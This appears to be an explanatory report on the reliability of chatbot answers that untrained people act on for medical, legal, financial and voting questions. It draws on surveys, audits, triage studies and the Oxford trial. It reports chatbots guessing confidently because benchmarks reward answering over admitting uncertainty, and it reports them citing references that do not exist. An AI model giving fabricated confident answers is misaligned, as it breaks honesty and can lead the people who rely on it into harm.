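# How Reliable Generative Models Are When Untrained People Use Them Without Expert Supervision

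## Ordinary people acting on machine answers without an expert

People with no professional training now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT medical, legal and financial questions, and some act on the reply before any doctor, lawyer or adviser has seen it. One person in Britain had heard from a bailiff, an officer who collects unpaid debts, about council tax on a property they had left months earlier. They asked a chatbot for "a script for me to say on the phone". The request comes from a collection of real conversations in *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, published by the British law reform charity JUSTICE in September 2026. The researchers have not yet assessed the quality of the replies, so it is unknown whether the script was legally sound, and someone without legal training would have had trouble judging it.

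A chatbot is the most familiar kind of generative model, a system that produces new text, code or images on request. Most chatbots run on a large language model. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. In outline, a developer adjusts billions of numerical settings, using text gathered mainly from the web, until the model predicts well which word comes next. The model then writes a reply by repeating that prediction word after word. The company that runs the chatbot puts standing instructions before the user's question, and recent chatbots can also fetch web pages that match the question and add them to the text the model works from. Fetched pages give the model source material for its answer, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that the answer is true. A fluent,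 plausible reply that is false or has no basis in any source is called a hallucination.

A hallucination looks like any other answer. A solicitor who read the bailiff script would check it against the rules on council tax and ask when the tenancy ended. The person who asked for it can judge it only by its tone and by whether it fits what they already believe. "Untrained" here refers to the field of the question, so a surgeon who asks a chatbot about a lease is an untrained user. Use is unsupervised when the person acts on an output that no qualified person has reviewed.

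### How many people ask

In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), about half of U.S. adults reported using chatbots, and roughly one in four used them daily. Pollsters have measured health questions most closely. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 U.S. adults, reported in Pew's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. This last use deserves particular attention because people who follow wrong advice to stay home don't see the doctor who could have corrected it.

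Other polls report different figures, mostly because they ask about different things. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* puts the share who get "medical advice" from a chatbot at 20% in February 2026. The June list was broader and included uses such as making sense of lab results, so the two figures do not show a 14-point rise in four months. The health policy organization KFF found in *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) that 32% had done so in the past year. Growth is clearer in a later KFF poll (2026), which found that 29% of adults used AI tools for health information at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17% in June 2024.

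JUSTICE and its research partner, the Administrative Fairness Lab, surveyed 3,287 people around the start of 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among 18-to-24-year-olds. The survey recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform, so people who are rarely online are probably missing and the true national figure may be lower.

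Only 6% of the chatbot users in that survey had used the chatbot alone, and on average they drew on 3.7 sources. But friends, search engines and government websites all counted as sources, so a person could consult several and still act without a qualified review. Only 33.9% of the chatbot users had sought a solicitor's advice, compared with 44.6% of the other people with disputes, though chatbot users went somewhat more often to legal helplines and to Citizens Advice, a free advice charity.

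*Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* (Kemp, Gallup, August 2026) reports that 18% of U.S. adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had asked an AI tool. Since three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, that is about one adult in seven. Only 3% of Americans had a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise, so low trust evidently does not stop people from asking, or stop some of them from acting on the answers. *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments*, a Verasight survey of 1,000 U.S. adults in March 2026, found that a quarter had used AI for their finances in some way. Nine percent of all adults had made a decision about saving, budgeting or spending based on what they learned, and 5% had made a specific investment. At least a third of those who used AI for their finances had therefore done something as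 a result.

Some of the demand for AI answers comes from people who cannot easily reach a professional. KFF found that 19% of people who use AI for health information gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. About 32% of adults with a legal problem in England and Wales get no professional support, according to research for the Legal Services Board, the regulator, summarized in Today's Family Lawyer's *Regulation and standards not designed with AI in mind*. For people without access to a professional, the realistic alternative to an unsupervised answer may be no answer, and a safeguard that only withholds answers would leave them no better off.

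### Misuse without bad intent

Engineers and psychologists studied how people rely on machines long before chatbots existed. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley set out four terms for how people deal with automation. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to turn automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor the machine poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, often because it has given too many false alarms. Abuse is the automation of a function by designers and managers without due regard for the effect on human performance, and it can lead to both misuse and disuse. If a health insurer replaced its nurse line with a chatbot without asking whether callers could recognize a bad answer, that would be abuse in this sense, and a caller who believed a bad answer would be misusing the chatbot.

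The technical term "misuse" does not carry the accusation that the word carries in ordinary speech. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review, uses it for cases in which people "inadvertently" break an assumption that the automation depends on, and so rely on it when they should not. In one of their cases, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

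*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment that measured misuse and disuse as error rates. Participants saw about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and had to decide whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Before they decided, a computer aid gave its verdict, which was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time depending on the group. Participants erred 27% of the time when the aid was wrong, the measure of misuse, and 13% of the time when it was right, the measure of disuse.

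In related experiments, participants saw the aid's verdict only after making their own decision, and they tended to rely on the aid too little. Even among those who learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81% chose to stake a small reward on their own decisions. The comparison is indirect because one experiment counted errors and the others recorded a choice. Still, it suggests that gullibility alone doesn't explain why people rely too much on machines, and that much depends on whether they see the machine's answer before or after forming their own. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually sees the machine's answer first.

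In malicious use, by contrast, the user intends harm and wants the system's help in causing it. Writers on AI risk often call this "misuse" too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), for instance, applies the word to weapons and cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists criminal activity, manipulation and cyberattacks under malicious use, and reliability problems under malfunctions. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarizes the malfunctions as fabricated information, flawed code and misleading medical advice, which can do harm when users accept them without checking.

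Malicious use and misuse by well-meaning people call for different safeguards. A filter against malicious use checks for signs of intent, such as a request for working malware. A parent's question about a feverish child contains no such sign, so the filter rightly lets it through, whether or not the chatbot will answer correctly. But the parent wants a correct answer and will help to get one. If the chatbot asks for the child's weight, the parent will supply it, and if it marks one sentence as doubtful and gives a pharmacist's number, the parent has good reason to call. A malware author would lie about their purpose if asked and ignore any referral. Safeguards that a determined adversary could easily defeat may therefore be worth having against misuse, because well-meaning users are not trying to defeat them.

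Cooperation has limits, though, because checking takes time and sometimes money, and people who see no reason for doubt won't check. In KFF's May 2026 poll, 56% of adults were confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot, as were 69% of those who used AI for health at least monthly. There is also the question of who should make the effort. The 272 experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but assigned the most responsibility for addressing those risks to developers and to governance actors such as regulators. The experts were rating 24 kinds of risk, however, and false answers to honest questions are only part of that range.

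### From a question to a harm

Harm of this sort takes several steps, as the example of the parent with the feverish child shows. The parent asks how much medicine to give but leaves out the child's weight (the question). The chatbot names a dose that would suit an older child (the answer). The parent reads it and finds it plausible (the judgment). The parent may compare the dose with the leaflet in the box (the check), and then either gives it or doesn't (the action). The child is unharmed or falls ill (the consequence). Judgment and check are easy to confuse, but judgment draws only on what the user already knows, while a check brings in another source. A check can still fail if the parent misreads the leaflet.

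Saeri and colleagues note that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises ranking risks by their impact weighted by their likelihood. Applied to a single use of a chatbot, this gives a short formula:

expected harm per use = P(answer wrong) × P(error not caught) × P(acted on) × severity

P stands for probability. The question and the answer determine the chance that the answer is wrong, and judgment and check determine the chance that the user misses the error. Each probability is conditional on the ones before it, so "error not caught" means the share of wrong answers that the user doesn't catch, and "acted on" means the share of those uncaught errors that someone acts on. Severity is the average damage when someone acts on an uncaught error.

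The table compares two models that each answer 1,000 questions. All of its numbers are invented.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) |
| Share of wrong answers not caught | 40% | 80% |
| Wrong answers that get through | 40 | 40 |
| Acted on (half of those) | 20 | 20 |
| Harm at $200 per case | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Expected harm per use | $4 | $4 |

The newer model makes half as many errors but causes the same amount of harm. If its better record also led people to act on 60% of the uncaught errors instead of half, 24 wrong answers would have consequences and the harm would rise to $4.80 per use. These harm figures are per use, so total harm would double if people asked twice as many questions.

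The share of errors that users fail to catch may rise as a model improves, because users who have met few errors may stop looking for them and the errors that remain may be subtler. Whether this happens, and how much, needs to be measured. The soldier experiment is evidence against it, since participants relied on the aid in much the same way whether it was right 60% or 90% of the time. If the uncaught share stays constant, halving the errors halves the harm. But Dzindolet and colleagues told participants the aid's accuracy early on, and they suggest that continual feedback might have changed the result. They also cite an earlier analysis of a monitoring task, in which the setting that worked best for the automated aid alone was not the best for the person and the aid together.

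The formula counts only the harm from wrong answers that people believe. A chatbot that nobody believed would get the best possible score, zero, even if its users ignored good advice to go to the hospital. Ignored good advice and harm to people who never get an answer should each be counted separately.

An average error rate conceals how often a system is wrong for a particular user. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time. Nine in ten of the questions it receives are common ones, and it gets 99% of those right, but it gets only 59% of the unusual ones right. A user with an unusual question therefore faces a 41% chance of error, and the reply may give no sign that the question was unusual. Lee and See use "specificity" for the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or situation rather than to the whole system. Someone who has had twenty good answers about recipes and train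 times has learned to trust the chatbot in general, and that trust is a poor guide to whether it can answer a question about an inheritance with property in two countries. Fortune (2026) quotes a financial planner who made the same objection to AI advice: "It doesn't really know your life; it's not asking you all the questions." A professional would ask about the second country before answering, because the user may not know that it makes a difference.

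## How often the answers are wrong

In tests published in 2026, the share of chatbot answers that failed ranged from about 4% to 90%. The lowest rate was for the best model on multiple-choice news questions, and the highest was for election answers graded on accuracy, bias and choice of sources together. The range is partly due to differences between models, but the testers also chose very different questions and counted different things as failures.

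### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces fluent false answers to the way developers train and test models. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns the patterns in a very large body of text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from a pattern. A model that has processed thousands of biographies has learned that a date follows "was born on", and it will produce a plausible date even for a person whose birthday appeared once in the text or never. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

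They make the point precise by comparing two tasks, writing true statements and sorting true statements from false ones. A model that wrote only true statements would give those statements high probability and false ones low probability, so anyone could use its probabilities to do the sorting. A model whose probabilities sort badly must therefore also write falsehoods. If the sorting test mixes true statements and random false ones equally, then, apart from correction terms that are usually small,

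rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors

For facts that follow no pattern, the minimum error rate is roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text occur only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contains an earlier version of this result. The result holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. A model could avoid false answers by always replying "I don't know", but it would then match its training text poorly.

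Developers then train the model further to give useful answers, and this training could teach it to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages that answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, which are standard tests for comparing models, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right. Under right-or-wrong marking, answering earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing pays whenever p is above zero. Even a random birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, beats a blank. Kalai and colleagues propose that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the test's instructions. The average score for answering is then

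p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by (1 − t), which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. So answering beats "I don't know" exactly when p is greater than t.

At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 at this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) If a model is 60% sure of the deadline for contesting a will, answering would earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so it would do better to say that it doesn't know. Under right-or-wrong marking, the same guess would earn 0.6 points on average. If the model were 80% sure, answering would earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average and would be the better choice under either system.

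If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, the confidence threshold for answering should be c/(1 + c). For a restaurant tip, where c might be 1, a model should answer when its confidence is above 50%. For a child's dose of medicine, where c might be 99, its confidence should be above 99%. Kalai and colleagues write that penalties for wrong answers would ideally reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem and the user. A chatbot usually has no information about how the person will use the answer.

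The result about pretraining is a theorem, but it describes a simplified setting. The argument about benchmarks shows what a model would do if it were trained only to get the highest score. Researchers would need to run an experiment with different scoring to learn how many false answers would disappear. The argument also shifts some responsibility to tests that the whole field uses, which benefits a developer whose own product gives false answers.

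Web search helps but does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than a blank when the search finds nothing useful. The account also barely covers omissions. An answer that correctly explains how to contest a will but leaves out the deadline contains nothing false, and such omissions make up a large share of the problems auditors find.

### What the audits counted

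A team led from the University of California, Los Angeles, judged 49.6% of chatbot answers to health questions problematic. In February 2025 the researchers put ten questions on each of five subjects to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, and two experts per subject rated the 250 answers, according to *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, a news report from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota. The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the rate. The paper, *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, appeared in BMJ Open. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* (2026) lists external funding for it.

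Of the 49 answers the experts rated highly problematic, 40 were responses to open-ended questions, the kind that ask for a list or an explanation. The chatbots did worst on nutrition and athletic performance and best on vaccines and cancer. They declined only two of the 250 questions and seldom added a caveat or disclaimer, which fits the argument that their training rewards them for answering.

Models can do much better on routine questions. In *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A*, GPT-5.5 and four other models gave 100 answers, none of which contained harmful advice or contradicted medical guidelines, though some omitted key information. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites earlier work by Draelos and colleagues on four older chatbots, in which 21.6% to 43.2%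 of replies to patients' questions were problematic but only 5% to 13% were unsafe. In the rosacea researchers' own test, the share of ChatGPT-5.2's references that did not exist ranged from 18.2% to 50.0%, so a user who tried to check an answer's sources would often have found nothing.

The finance figure of 57% comes from Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026). Saturn, which ran the test itself, is a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers, so it has a commercial interest in how people see general-purpose chatbots. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that 18 models answered 121 questions five times each, and that the headline figure averages the 17 models still in service. The questions ranged from general financial literacy to multi-part problems involving several interacting tax rules. An answer passed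 only if it included every required figure, rule, warning and deadline.

Many answers fail a standard this strict even when most of their content is right. Suppose each answer needs eight items and a model gets each item right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would pass 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the questions, which happens to be the average pass rate in Saturn's test. Incomplete answers made up 55.5% of the failures, invented rules 6.1% and outdated guidance 2.3%, so the result does not mean that 57% of the answers told the user something false. The strict standard is still defensible, because a missing deadline can cost a taxpayer as much as a wrong one.

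The failure rate in Saturn's test also depended on how hard the question was and which product answered it. Models failed 46% of the easiest questions and 88% of the hard ones. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid models 49%. Claude Opus 5, a paid model, did best, failing 39% of all questions and 67% of the hard ones.

MIT Sloan describes a test in which researchers asked 1,000 ordinary adults to write their own requests for spending and investment advice. The researchers judged the replies of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 and Gemini against an economic model of a person's lifetime finances. The chatbots gave sound broad advice, such as saving while working, holding diversified stock funds, and reducing the share in stocks after age 45. They were weaker at adjusting to shocks such as unemployment. These results are consistent with Saturn's, since advice can be broadly right and still leave out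 the figure or deadline that a strict grader requires.

The consulting firm Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, according to McQue's report for the broadcaster NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The testers used real voters' questions. In the October results, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. McQue reports that Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, while the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version.

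In June, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni tested six models on voting questions for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). They chose ten states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, so the results don't estimate performance nationwide. Overall, 29% of answers in English and 45% in Spanish were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. The English rate ranged from 11% for GPT-5.5 to 39% for Meta's Muse Spark, but each model answered each question only once, and the testers had to query Meta's chatbot by a different method.

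The summary describes only the 12% of English answers that were outdated or inaccurate as able to meaningfully mislead voters. But the grading rules define an "incomplete" answer as one that could lead to a voter having a ballot rejected, missing a deadline or being turned away at the polling place. By that definition, all 29% of the answers, including the incomplete ones, could prevent someone's vote from being counted.

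The table lists each audit's headline rate and a narrower count from the same test. The highest headline rate comes from a Forum AI study reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

| Test | Headline failure rate | Narrower count |
|---|---|---|
| Health, CIDRAP | 49.6% somewhat or highly problematic | 19.6% highly problematic |
| Finance, Randall | 57% missing or wrong on at least one required item | About 25% failed for a reason other than incompleteness |
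| Voting, Bot Mutiny | 13.9% wrong or outdated | 5.9% could mislead a voter |
| Voting, de la Fuente and colleagues | 29% incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 12% outdated or inaccurate |
| Elections, Bloomberg Government | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or sources | Nearly 36% contained a factual error |

### Accuracy when there is one right answer

Factual benchmarks avoid some of these grading problems by asking questions with a single correct answer. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes one that researchers built from same-day BBC reports, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. Over two weeks in February 2026, six chatbots with web access answered 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%.

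More than 70% of the errors arose because the chatbots found no relevant page or relied on a similar page with different facts. When they found the right article, they nearly always extracted the right answer. Accuracy in Hindi averaged 79.3%, about ten points below the next-lowest region, largely because the chatbots used English-language sources when they failed to find the Hindi articles.

Accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points when the researchers removed the answer options and let the chatbots reply freely. It also fell when they added one false detail, such as a wrong attribution, to each question. The four leading models tested had scored between 88% and 96% on well-formed questions, but with the false detail Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 only 19%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but still answered only 55% of the questions correctly. People who half-remember a news story supply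 false details without meaning to, so the scores on well-formed questions probably overstate the accuracy they will get.

Many real questions have no single right answer. For *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected 3,077 requests for information from real conversations with chatbots, then trained software to classify more than 1.8 million further prompts. Over a third of the requests for information concerned sensitive subjects such as health, money or law, and 60% called for interpretation or judgment, such as comparing two courses of action. A factual benchmark gives little guidance on how well a chatbot handles requests that call for judgment.

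### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The next month, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, advising less urgent care than the patient needed. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a release from the researchers' institution, describes the test. The team wrote 60 patient scenarios, and three physicians set the correct urgency of each using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The researchers collected 960 responses by testing 16 variants of each scenario, for instance changing the patient's race or adding someone who played down the symptoms.

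The scale had four levels: A meant care at home, B a doctor's appointment in the coming weeks, C an appointment within one to two days, and D immediate emergency care. Only four of the 60 scenarios had D as the sole correct answer. The headline rate is therefore based on 16 responses to each of these four scenarios, or 64 in total, of which 33 recommended less urgent care.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined those 64 responses in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The four scenarios cover two conditions, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each described once with measurements and once with symptoms alone. ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses (88%) but ketoacidosis in only 5 of 32 (16%), so the 51.6% is an average of two very different rates. Mount Sinai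 also reports good performance on textbook emergencies such as stroke, but the 51.6% does not include those cases.

Ramaswamy's team had required ChatGPT Health to choose a letter, use only the information in the message and ask no clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues, most of them at Macquarie University in Sydney, tested how much these instructions affected the result. They ran the 60 scenarios, without the 16 variants, through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also had a language model rewrite each scenario as a patient might put it, with no facts added or removed, and a physician checked the rewrites. The models under-triaged the four emergencies at very different rates:

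| Patient's message | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter, under the original instructions | 17% |
| Original wording | Free prose | 35% |
| Patient's own style | Free prose | 50% |
| Patient's own style | One letter only | 21% |

The prose answers scored worse mainly because they were conditional. When a message described the symptoms of ketoacidosis without measurements, the models typically told the person to check their glucose and ketones immediately and be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then converted each reply into a letter. They were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often scored this advice as C. When the researchers sent the same message and required a single letter, all six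 models chose D in both runs. Every prose answer counted as under-triage was a C, one level too low.

The models did badly on the symptoms-only asthma scenario in every format. Even under the original instructions, they chose D, the answer scored as correct, in only 4 of 12 runs. The physician who audited a sample of the answers did not think D was the only defensible choice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, so some of the measured error may be disagreement between doctors.

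Requiring models to answer with a letter does not always improve the score. In an earlier experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran their own asthma case 25 times per model in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer in prose. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of the letter runs and all 25 prose runs, while both Claude models recommended it in every run in both formats.

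These experiments show that the measured rate depends on the format. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, so the results do not establish that it is safe. The six models gave a new answer for each format, so part of the gap between 50% and 21% may come from different advice rather than different scoring of the same advice.

The main replication also left out the 16 variants. The six models' 17% should therefore be compared with ChatGPT Health's result on the basic versions of the four emergencies, where it under-triaged one of four. Context may explain some of the difference between one in four and 33 in 64. In a smaller check, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave two models all 16 variants of the two emergencies described by symptoms alone. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care all 32 times. Claude Opus 4.6 did so only 16 times, so ChatGPT Health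 was not the only model with a failure rate near 50%. Opus had particular trouble when the message contained an "anchor", a detail that steers the reader toward a certain judgment.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the product that people use and showed that it often recommended less urgent care for asthma than their physicians thought right. Sixteen variants of a case help show whether irrelevant details change the advice, but they add no new illnesses. Two conditions are too few to estimate an error rate for emergencies in general.

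A larger benchmark suggests that the gap between letters and prose extends beyond these four cases. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 527 cases with a clear correct level of urgency. All 12 under-triaged more often in conversation than when they had to choose a level. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate at choosing a level, but in conversation its under-triage rose from 7% to 26%, while advice that was too urgent fell from 8% to under 3%. GPT-5.4 was 77% accurate in both formats, but its under-triage doubled from 9% to 18% in conversation. A language model again scored the prose, though it agreed with human raters at least as often as the raters agreed with each other.

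Chatbots answer people in prose, so weaknesses in that prose matter even if a model would have scored better when told to answer with a single letter. "Go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" is good advice for someone who owns a meter and will use it. Someone who reads only "be seen today" may wait until evening. None of these tests let a patient reply, but in an Oxford trial members of the public held the conversation themselves.

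### What an error rate has to specify

A user needs to know which questions the testers asked and how they chose them before applying a published error rate. A rate from questions written to elicit misinformation is a poor guide to the error rate on routine questions. The number of separate cases also matters, since repeating four cases many times does not make them representative.

An error rate also applies only to the version of the product tested and the date of the test. A report of the rate should state the language, whether web search was on, and whether the testers used the free version, a paid one or a developer interface. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on October 20 that ChatGPT now used official voting information compiled by Democracy Works, an election information organization. An error rate measured in June may therefore not apply to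 the answers ChatGPT users received in November.

What counts as a wrong answer depends on the grading standard. A user needs to know whether omissions count, who decided the correct answer, and how often experts disagreed about it. Users also need separate rates for different kinds of error, because needless advice to visit an emergency department wastes time and money, while false reassurance can be fatal. They can't work out which mistake to expect from a single rate that combines the two.

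Saturn's test is a fairly close match for someone in Britain who asks a free chatbot a complicated question about inheritance tax, provided the chatbot uses one of the models tested. Free models failed 63% of all questions, and free and paid models together failed 88% of the hard ones. Free models probably failed more than 88% of the hard questions, but Randall doesn't report their rate. These failure rates are reason enough to have someone check an answer before acting on it, but the reader can't tell from them whether a particular answer is wrong or which figure or deadline is missing.

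## What goes wrong between the user's question and the model's answer

In most tests of chatbot accuracy, researchers write the questions and grade the replies. In ordinary use, an untrained person decides what to mention, reads the reply and decides what to do about it, so a chatbot that scores well alone may be of little use to that person. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured the difference in a randomized trial run from the University of Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

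### The Oxford trial

The researchers gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them to respond as if the symptoms were their own. Three doctors had drafted ten scenarios and revised each one until they agreed on which of five levels of care was right: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner (GP), urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and the researchers combined their lists into an answer key. Each scenario contained irrelevant details, such as what the patient was studying at university, so participants had to work out which facts to pass on.

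The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants then chose a level of care and named the conditions that led them to choose it. An answer passed if at least one of those conditions was in the key. Each person completed up to two scenarios, and each group supplied 600 answers. For comparison, the researchers also gave the models the full scenarios and asked them the same two questions directly.

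| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Model in conversation with a user | 66% to 73%, depending on the model | Not reported |
| User's final answer, with a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Final answer in the control group | 1.76 times the odds of chatbot users | No significant difference |

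Odds are the number of people who succeed divided by the number who fail. If a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, their odds were 0.5. The control group's odds would then be 0.88, meaning about 47% of them named one. The control group was also more likely to name a condition on the doctors' list of serious ones.

The choice of care matters more to a patient's safety than the name of the condition, and the chatbots neither improved nor worsened that choice. Across the trial, 43% of answers about the level of care were right, against 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had. Adam Mahdi, whose laboratory ran the trial, told Science News, in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. His explanation fits the results for conditions well,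 but it fits those for level of care less well because the models alone chose the wrong level 44% of the time. Even a user who passed on every fact and followed the advice exactly would often have gone to the wrong place.

### Facts missing from the question

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, and nine never did. One user with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, although all three details could have pointed to gallstones.

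The scenario had given participants these facts, so they knew the symptoms, but the researchers point out that patients may not know which symptoms are important. Some participants may also have made little effort because they were being paid £2.25 and were not ill.

Doctors make up for incomplete accounts by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's account matched their final diagnosis.

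For *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated 12 of the longer chatbot conversations from the Oxford trial, using an instrument that assesses how medical school applicants deal with patients. The models were almost always polite but seldom asked targeted questions. None of the eight conversations with GPT-4o or Llama 3 earned a positive rating for structure, which covers obtaining the essential facts.

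One of the 12 users first wrote only that they had a pain in their tummy. The chatbot expressed sympathy and asked about food and stress. When the user added that the pain was bad, lasted up to an hour and followed big meals, the chatbot suggested indigestion and recommended smaller meals and a walk after eating. It mentioned seeing a GP only after the user asked whether to see one. The experts rated this conversation positively for sensitivity, even though the chatbot failed to get the information it needed.

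A single missing fact can change the advice completely. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes GPT-4o's replies to two users who asked about the same scenario, a subarachnoid hemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. Both users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one wrote that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that user to go to the emergency room and the other to rest in a dark room and consider painkillers.

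Bean and colleagues present the two replies as inconsistent answers to very similar messages, but one message left out that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of this kind of bleeding. A doctor who heard about the stiff neck would have asked how the headache began. Users can leave important facts out of legal questions too, such as the end date of the tenancy in the bailiff case.

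### Choosing among the chatbot's suggestions

Incomplete questions do not explain everything that went wrong. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, but users named one in their final answers only about half as often.

The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users listed 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant. Users' choices were therefore less than five percentage points more accurate than random picks from the chatbots' suggestions would have been.

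A conversation in the study by Amelung and colleagues suggests why the choice was hard. A user playing a 26-year-old new mother reported exhaustion and breathlessness, and the chatbot listed the symptoms of a heart attack. The user then wrote that she had almost fainted and looked pale. The chatbot listed dehydration, heat exhaustion, anemia and low blood sugar, without ranking them or explaining which symptoms pointed to which condition. Anemia was one of the conditions in the trial's ten scenarios. When the user asked whether the situation was urgent, the chatbot said it depended on her symptoms and medical history, but did not ask about either.

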